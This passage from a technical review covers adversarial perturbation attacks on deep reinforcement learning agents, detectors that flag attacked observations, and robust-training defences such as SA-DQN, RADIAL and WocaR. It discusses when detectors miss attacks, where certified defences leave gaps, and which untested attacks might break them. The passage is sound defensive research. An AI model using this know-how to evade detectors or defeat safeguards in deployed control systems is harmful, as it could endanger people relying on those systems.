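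Perturbation size is a simpler explanation. FGSM and the momentum attacks typically use most or all of a fixed budget, while the other three attacks look for small perturbations, and a larger perturbation probably leaves a clearer trace. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen don't give the sizes, so the effect of an attack's objective can't be separated from that of its perturbation size.

The policy's confidence could also affect detection. The detector divides its step by the length of the gradient, so the step is long where the policy is confident and the loss is flat, and short where two actions nearly tie. Over a short step the loss is closer to linear, which brings D towards zero and away from the negative values of clean observations. DeepFool stops near a tie, where the detector's step is short. A Carlini–Wagner attack with a high κ, such as the 10 in Korkmaz's later Atari settings, makes the policy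 confident in the new action, so the observation looks more like a clean one. The odds detector's results fit this explanation, since noise is less likely to change the policy's action when the policy prefers it by a wide margin.

Failed attacks may also lower the measured detection rates. If a Carlini–Wagner search fails and returns the original observation, a detector should flag it only about 1% of the time. If 14% of searches failed, a detector that caught every successful perturbation would have a measured rate of about 86%, close to the average for Carlini–Wagner.

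Comparing the attacks at equal length, excluding failed attempts, would help separate these explanations. Repeating the Carlini–Wagner attack at different values of κ would show how much confidence matters. Plotting detection against lost return would show whether the attacks that are harder to detect simply do less harm.

### A 1% false-alarm rate over an episode

In an episode of 1,000 decisions without an attack, a 1% false-alarm rate produces ten false alarms on average. If alarms were independent, the chance of an episode with none would be about 0.004%. Similar frames tend to trigger alarms together, which makes an episode without alarms more likely but doesn't change the average. An agent that stopped at every alarm would rarely finish an episode. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 independent decisions at 1%, the rate per decision would have to be about 0.001%, and the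 detector would catch fewer attacks at that threshold.

If an attacker perturbs every observation, a defender can count alarms instead of reacting to each one, and the differences in detection rate between the attacks then hardly matter. The curvature detector's lowest rate against the six standard attacks is 68.7%, for elastic net in Seaquest, and even that gives about 687 alarms in 1,000 decisions, compared with ten in a normal episode.

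False alarms matter more if the attacker perturbs only a few observations. The critical point attack on Pong needed about two Carlini–Wagner perturbations per point, or 42 in a 21-point game of roughly 1,400 decisions. At the 85% detection rate for Carlini–Wagner in Pong, the defender would get about 36 real alarms and 14 false ones. The total would still be suspicious by the end of the game, but the defender could not be sure which alarms were real. Two well-timed perturbations can also decide a point before the number of alarms has risen noticeably.

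The defender also needs a way to respond to an alarm. Schott and colleagues describe skipping the suspicious observation, which works if the agent doesn't have to act on every observation, but a car approaching a corner may have to.

The 1% rate comes from ordinary play. Clean observations might trigger more alarms in the unusual situations that an attacked agent can reach.

### Other detectors and later tests

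Schott and colleagues list a detector for policies from 2017, and the activation-based detector that caught FGSM dates from 2021, although Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen describe their later method as the first to detect adversarial manipulation in deep reinforcement learning. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also includes AD3, which monitors the distribution of the agent's actions, and a framework that looks for high-frequency patterns in the observations.

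The closest later comparison comes from He and colleagues, who applied two general-purpose detectors to 1,000 attacked observations per attack in each of three Atari games. EPS-AD measures how far an observation's statistics are from those of natural ones, and layer regression uses the uneven effect of an attack on a network's layers. EDGE, one of the attacks, uses Carlini–Wagner perturbations at steps that it identifies as critical. AAT is He and colleagues' own attack, a trained network that generates each perturbation from the history of the episode. These are the detection rates for EPS-AD:

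| Attack | Pong | Seaquest | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 83% | 87% | 79% |
| EDGE (Carlini–Wagner) | 63% | 64% | 61% |
| PA-AD | 52% | 66% | 59% |
| AAT | 45% | 43% | 47% |

Layer regression, a detector that doesn't measure curvature, also caught FGSM perturbations more easily than Carlini–Wagner ones. The gap in Pong was much smaller, with 77% of FGSM and 71% of Carlini–Wagner perturbations detected. He and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates, and a detector that flagged every observation would score 100% on their test, so their percentages are not comparable with those from 2023.

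Most recent work on policies concerns faults and unfamiliar conditions rather than optimised attacks. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on a DQN agent in LunarLander. Several detected perturbed observations accurately, but delayed observations and changes in how the environment responds to actions were harder to detect. One detector predicts the next state and raises an alarm only if its error exceeds the largest error on held-out normal data. This rule should cause far fewer false alarms than a 1% threshold but miss subtler problems.

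Other designs also use the sequence of observations, which the curvature detector ignores. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), a study of attacks on a power system, argues that a false observation must be plausible both on its own and given the previous one. *DEEDEE* (2025) summarises an agent's recent history with two features, whereas an earlier detector needed hundreds. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) trains a model of normal transitions and adds a statistical guarantee on the detection rate. Such guarantees generally assume that future data resemble the calibration data, and an attacker can break that assumption. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ten separately trained policies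 in each of six environments, which helps show whether a detector works beyond a single training run. *PolicyGuard* (2026) checks each step for hidden triggers that an attacker planted during training.

Robots offer a check that Atari agents lack, because joint sensors measure the arm's position independently of the camera. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* compares this position with the robot's location as indicated by the model's image features. Across eight attacks on OpenVLA, the average AUROC ranged from 0.974 to 0.999. AUROC is the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher score than a random clean one. It can't replace a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. If 1% of clean images scored higher than every attacked image and the other 99% scored lower than every attacked image, the AUROC would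 be 0.99, but a detector with a false-alarm rate just under 1% would catch no attacks.

In tests on a physical arm, the method detected the patch in all 20 attacked trials. The defence also masks suspicious parts of the image, and the robot completed 16 of the 20 trials with it, compared with 5 of 20 without it. The attacks were visible patches and an image of a second robot arm, so the results don't show how well the method would detect small changes to every pixel. The method could also miss an attack that changes the model's representation of an object but not of the robot.

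*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether movement in the camera images agrees with the robot's own motion. When fixed patterns were overlaid on part of the image, the system raised π0's task success from 49.3% to 90.3%. When the camera feed froze, the system stopped the robot safely in every trial. Neither test used perturbations optimised against the policy.

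## How the attacks fare against policies trained to resist them

A detector leaves the policy as vulnerable as before. Other defences change the training so that small perturbations no longer change the agent's actions. Simply perturbing some of the training observations worked badly on Atari. In 2020 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a DQN trained with half of its frames under attack scored 22,944 in RoadRunner without an attack and 14 with one. Later attack studies test their method, SA-DQN (for "state-adversarial"), more often than any other defence.

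### The penalty and the certificate

SA-DQN adds a penalty to DQN's usual training loss. For each observation s in a training batch, with preferred action a*, the penalty is

max( max over s′ within ε of s of [ max_{a≠a*} Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, a*) ], −c )

The expression in square brackets is the strongest rival's lead over a*, which the Carlini–Wagner attack is designed to make positive. Training lowers the largest lead that any allowed perturbation could give a rival. The small constant c corresponds to κ in the attack. Once a* leads by at least c under every allowed perturbation, the penalty stops falling.

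On the toy policy at (0.5, 0.5), an L∞ perturbation with ε = 0.05 can cut A's lead over either rival to 0.05. The agent still takes A, but with c = 0.1 the penalty would still favor a larger lead.

In a deep network, the defender can search for the worst perturbation with PGD, but PGD may miss it. Convex relaxation instead replaces each nonlinear activation function with a simpler convex region that contains it, which gives an upper bound on how far another action's score can rise above the chosen action's. If this bound is zero or less for every other action, no attack within the perturbation budget can change which action the policy chooses. This proof is called a certificate, and each certificate covers a single observation.

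Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 1/255 per pixel and counted how many decisions in 50 test episodes had a certificate. Ten-step PGD within this limit cut an ordinary DQN's score from 21 to −21 in Pong, from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist. These are the scores for SA-DQN, without and with the attack:

| Game | Trained with PGD | Trained with convex relaxation | Decisions with a certificate (convex version) |
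|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 → 21.0 | 21.0 → 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 33.9 → 23.7 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,245 → 1,006 | 1,235 → 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 34,032 → 20,402 | 44,638 → 44,732 | 47.5% |

Fifty PGD steps did no more damage to the convex version than ten steps did. Training that version took about 50 hours on one graphics card, compared with 15 for an ordinary DQN.

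The PGD version had no certificates in any game, although it kept its full score in Pong. A bound can be too loose to prove something that is true. On the toy policy with ε = 0.05, Q_A ranges from 1.35 to 1.65 and Q_C from 1.0 to 1.4. Because these ranges overlap, bounding the two values separately can't prove that Q_A always exceeds Q_C, but bounding their difference can. In a deep network, even the bound on the difference tends to be loose unless training has kept it tight.

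A certificate for every decision in an episode also guarantees the score from that starting point. Each uncertified decision multiplies the number of possible courses of play, so twenty such decisions with three possible actions each allow about 3.5 billion.

### Carlini–Wagner perturbations below the certified limit

In 2021, Korkmaz ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on SA-DQN policies in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. In all three games, the attack produced perturbations that changed the preferred action while altering each pixel by less than 1/255. Korkmaz concluded that the attack overcomes the certified defence.

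A valid certificate is a proof about every perturbation within the limit, so no attack within that limit can overturn it. Unless there was a programming or rounding error, the attack must have succeeded on observations that had no certificate. According to the original rates, 52.5% of the convex version's decisions in RoadRunner had no certificate, compared with about 1.6% of decisions in BankHeist.

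Freeway is harder to explain, because certificates covered all of the convex version's decisions there. Korkmaz does not say which version of SA-DQN the experiment used. If it used the PGD version, the result does not conflict with the certificates. If it used the convex version, a newly trained policy might have a lower certification rate than the original, or the attacked observation might be unlike any in the 50 test episodes. Running the certificate calculation on the attacked observations would settle the question.

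The experiment shows that such perturbations exist, but Korkmaz doesn't report how often the search succeeded or how much return the agent lost, and both could be small. In RoadRunner, the convex version lost no return under PGD even though more than half of its decisions lacked a certificate.

Korkmaz also compared the perturbations' spatial frequencies. A low-frequency pattern varies slowly across the image, like a faint brightening of one side, while a high-frequency pattern changes from pixel to pixel. The perturbations for SA-DQN had a larger share of their energy at low frequencies than those for ordinary policies. SA-DQN's training seems to have removed much of the sensitivity to fine-grained patterns but left the policy vulnerable to smoother ones. However, the comparison includes only successful perturbations, so for SA-DQN it may reflect a minority of unusual observations.

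Korkmaz's pixel-blanking maps were also far more concentrated for SA-DQN. The equivalent number of equally sensitive pixels, out of 7,056, fell from 1,099 to 128 in RoadRunner, from 1,475 to 24 in BankHeist, from 2,887 to 419 in Freeway and from 2,480 to 4 in Pong. This concentration partly reflects the defence's success, because a pixel registers on the map only if blanking it changes the action. In BankHeist, the maps for the two policies showed similar patterns at or near the fuel gauge, so some of the original sensitivity remained.

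### Directions taken from ordinary policies

An attacker may not need access to the resistant policy at all. In the shared-features study, Korkmaz also tried reused directions, each computed in one state of an ordinary policy, on SA-DQN policies. These are the average impacts:

| Game | Gaussian noise | Direction from the same game | Direction from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.023 | 0.397 | 0.546 |
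| Pong | 0.019 | 1.000 | 0.659 |
| BankHeist | 0.061 | 0.758 | 0.241 |

The other game was CrazyClimber for the RoadRunner and Pong results.

The study does not name the attack that produced the directions for this test, and how much SA-DQN helped depends on which attack it was. If it was elastic net, SA-DQN cut the damage in RoadRunner by more than half compared with ordinary policies in the same test, but made almost no difference in the other two games.

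Korkmaz writes in a later paper that the test used Carlini–Wagner. If so, the BankHeist direction did six times as much harm to the resistant policy as the same kind of direction had done to the ordinary one. A lucky choice of starting state could explain the gap if each result rests on a single direction.

The transfer results do not contradict the certificates either, because the study fixed the perturbation's Euclidean length rather than the largest change to any pixel. Changing every pixel of an 84-by-84 frame by 1/255 gives a length of 0.33, but a perturbation of that length could also change a single pixel by a third of the brightness range. In Pong, certificates covered every decision of the original convex policy, so an impact of 1.0 implies that the perturbation changed some pixel by more than 1/255 or that the tested policy lacked those certificates. Repeating the test with the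 change to each pixel capped at 1/255 would show whether transfer also works within the range that SA-DQN trains for.

### Can the sensitivities be both shared and disjoint?

Korkmaz concluded from the transfer test that ordinary and adversarially trained policies share "the exact same high-sensitivity directions". The 2024 study seems to contradict this. In it, Korkmaz computed the main sensitive direction, G, for SA-DQN policies in four games and found that it was concentrated on fewer pixels than in ordinary policies, and in different places. Korkmaz describes the patterns as disjoint.

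Both results can be true because they measure different things. Suppose an ordinary policy's preferred action leads by 0.4 − 4x − y, and a resistant policy's by 0.4 − x − 4y. The ordinary policy is most sensitive to x and the resistant one to y, so images of their main directions would highlight different pixels. Raising x by slightly more than 0.1 changes the ordinary policy's action, and raising it by slightly more than 0.4 also changes the resistant policy's. A large enough perturbation can therefore harm a policy even if its direction is far from the one to which the policy is most sensitive.

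"Exact same" therefore overstates the result of the transfer test, and "disjoint" does not mean that the resistant policy is immune to the ordinary policy's directions. The 2024 comparison also relies on looking at images. Λ could measure the overlap, but Korkmaz does not report it between the two kinds of training.

The two frequency results also look inconsistent, but they measure different things. The 2021 result describes perturbations that change an action, and for SA-DQN these leaned towards low frequencies. The 2024 result describes G, an average over many gradients, whose spectrum was more evenly spread than for ordinary policies. This spread follows from G's concentration in a few pixels, since any pattern confined to a few pixels has a broad spectrum.

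Korkmaz also tracked the size of the loss gradient over time in RoadRunner, Freeway and Pong. In RoadRunner and Freeway, it fluctuated much more sharply for SA-DQN than for the ordinary policy. The plots are standardised, so they show how unevenly each policy's sensitivity is spread over time, but not which policy is more sensitive overall. A policy that is confident nearly all the time and undecided at a few moments would produce this pattern. An attacker who can choose when to attack might exploit those moments, but only if a wrong action then reduces the agent's reward.

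### Ordinary image changes

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, compared optimised perturbations with changes that require no knowledge of the policy, such as a slight rotation or a shift of one or two pixels. On ordinary policies, brightness and contrast changes did about as much harm as the Carlini–Wagner attack in four of five games. In JamesBond they did more, with an impact of 0.913 against 0.451 for Carlini–Wagner.

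Korkmaz then applied the changes to SA-DQN and to RADIAL, another defence, in two games:

| Image change | BankHeist: SA-DQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: ordinary | Pong: SA-DQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
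| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Almost every change ruined almost every policy, so these figures are weak evidence of which training method is better. The one large difference was in BankHeist, where blur hardly affected SA-DQN. Blur removes fine detail, so a policy that relies less on it should tolerate blur, but RADIAL did not.

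The stronger evidence against adversarial training comes from tests that varied the strength of each change. Raising the brightness by 3.1 to 20 units made the adversarially trained policy collapse but had a negligible effect on the ordinary one. If these are levels on the 0–255 scale, as Korkmaz's other settings suggest, the smallest harmful change was about three times the certified limit. A uniform brightening has the lowest possible spatial frequency, so this result fits the low-frequency weakness Korkmaz found in 2021. Zhang and colleagues' framework would let a defender train against brightness shifts, but they trained their Atari policies only against small, independent changes to each pixel.

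The claim that ordinary image changes hurt resistant policies more than attacks do needs care. The 2023 study did not run the Carlini–Wagner attack on these policies, so the comparison has to be with results such as SA-DQN's near-perfect scores under PGD at 1/255. The changes also differ greatly in size. PGD at 1/255 alters each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, while rotating an image by a degree or two can alter a pixel at an object's edge by most of that range.

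Korkmaz replies that pixel differences are the wrong measure of visibility. By a measure based on the internal activations of image networks, a perspective change in Pong was 0.014 from the original, compared with 0.613 for a Carlini–Wagner perturbation. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more critical of such image changes in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*. They found that people can see the changes or that defences can remove them by reconstructing the observation with a diffusion model. Their own attack edits the image's content, for example by deleting a pedestrian at a crossing. It cut rewards by more than half and broke every defence they tested, but such edits far exceed the small budgets that SA-DQN covers.

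### Later defences

RADIAL, from 2021, computes the range that each Q-value can take within the perturbation budget. It penalises overlap between the chosen action's range and the others, with more weight on actions whose Q-values are further below the chosen action's. On the toy policy with ε = 0.05, the ranges of B and C both overlap A's by 0.05. For each of these actions, RADIAL adds half the Q-value gap from A to the overlap and multiplies the sum by the gap, so the penalty is 0.03 for B and 0.06 for C.

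WocaR trains an extra network to estimate the return under continued attack. For each next state, this network uses the worst action that an allowed perturbation could cause. According to *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), SA methods aim to keep the attacked policy close to the normal one, RADIAL aims to limit the training loss under attack, and WocaR aims to favour actions that stay good under attack.

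Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, question whether making a policy robust must reduce its performance. Zhang and colleagues had proved in 2020 that, under the strongest attack, there may be no single policy that is best in every state. Li and colleagues proved that the ordinary optimal policy is best in every state under such an attack if the right action for each allowed false observation is also right for the true state. They argue that states that break this condition are very rare in complex tasks. Such states can still matter, as when a car is near a wall and its GPS reading is slightly wrong.

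CAR-DQN is based on the view that ordinary training leaves policies vulnerable because it reduces the average error in the Q-values, while an attacker looks for the few observations where the error is large. It therefore trains on an approximation of the largest error. In the first paper on the method, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), CAR-DQN beat earlier defences in RoadRunner with and without an attack. It roughly matched them in three other Atari games, except that it scored 60% higher in Freeway under MinBest, an attack that makes the preferred action less likely.

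For robot control, *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) compares the PPO versions of these defences. SA-RL is the end-to-end learned attacker, and the budgets are 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d:

| Task and defence | No attack | Action difference | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, SA | 3,518 | 3,045 | 1,407 | 1,476 | 1,286 |
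| Hopper, RADIAL | 3,254 | 2,558 | 1,307 | 993 | 1,696 |
| Hopper, WocaR | 3,629 | 3,150 | 1,171 | 1,452 | 2,124 |
| Walker2d, SA | 4,875 | 4,833 | 2,775 | 3,356 | 997 |
| Walker2d, WocaR | 4,226 | 4,373 | 3,358 | 2,385 | 1,064 |

The strongest attack on each policy cut its return by between 63% and 80%, and on Hopper that attack was different for each defence. In 2020, the strongest attack that Zhang and colleagues tried reduced the return of their best Walker2d policy to 2,468. PA-AD reduced a similar policy's return to 997, close to the 914 that an undefended policy had kept under the 2020 attacks. Some defences hold up better. On Humanoid, the 2020 attacks lowered the best SA policy's return only from 6,624 to 6,074, while ordinary PPO's fell from 5,271 to 884.

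One defense alternates between training the agent and training an attacker against it. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that the original form of this method, ATLA, is hard to apply to Atari images, and develops a virtual form of the alternation for agents that learn from stored experience.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, avoid training an attacker. Their method, Advis, uses episodes from normal training to estimate what the return would have been under attack. It weights each return by the likelihood of the recorded actions under the worst perturbations, divided by their normal likelihood. These weights become unusable over long episodes, so Advis uses short stretches of each one. If the perturbations made every action 10% less likely, for example, the weight after 50 steps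 would be about 0.005.

They also found that the attacker settings that work best against one agent often fail against another, so they tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, while earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. Against these attackers, Advis had better worst-case returns than the earlier defences.

### Which attacks the defences have faced

| Defence | Tasks | Attacks in the tests | Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool or elastic net? |
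|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | Atari | PGD | Not in the original tests; Korkmaz later used Carlini–Wagner |
| RADIAL-DQN | Atari | ACADIA, momentum | Carlini–Wagner, in Ali and colleagues' tests |
| CAR-DQN | Atari | PGD, MinBest | None |
| SA, RADIAL and WocaR with PPO | Simulated robots | Random, critic, action difference, robust Sarsa, SA-RL, PA-AD | None |
| Advis | Simulated robots | Learned attackers | None |
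| Fine-tuning under *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* | Simulated robots | Critic gradient within a Euclidean limit | None |

The gap is expected for robots with continuous actions, because no two actions tie. On Atari, how much it matters depends on the certificates. For the original convex SA-DQN policies in Pong and Freeway, the certificates already show that none of these attacks, with perturbations of up to 1/255, can change the action on the tested observations.

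In RoadRunner, and for every policy trained with PGD, most or all of the evidence of robustness comes from attacks that may have missed harmful perturbations. PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, so it can stall as earlier attacks did against defensive distillation. A second test using PGD with the Carlini–Wagner margin loss would take little compute. Nobody appears to have published the return of an SA-DQN policy under DeepFool, or under elastic-net perturbations computed on the policy itself.
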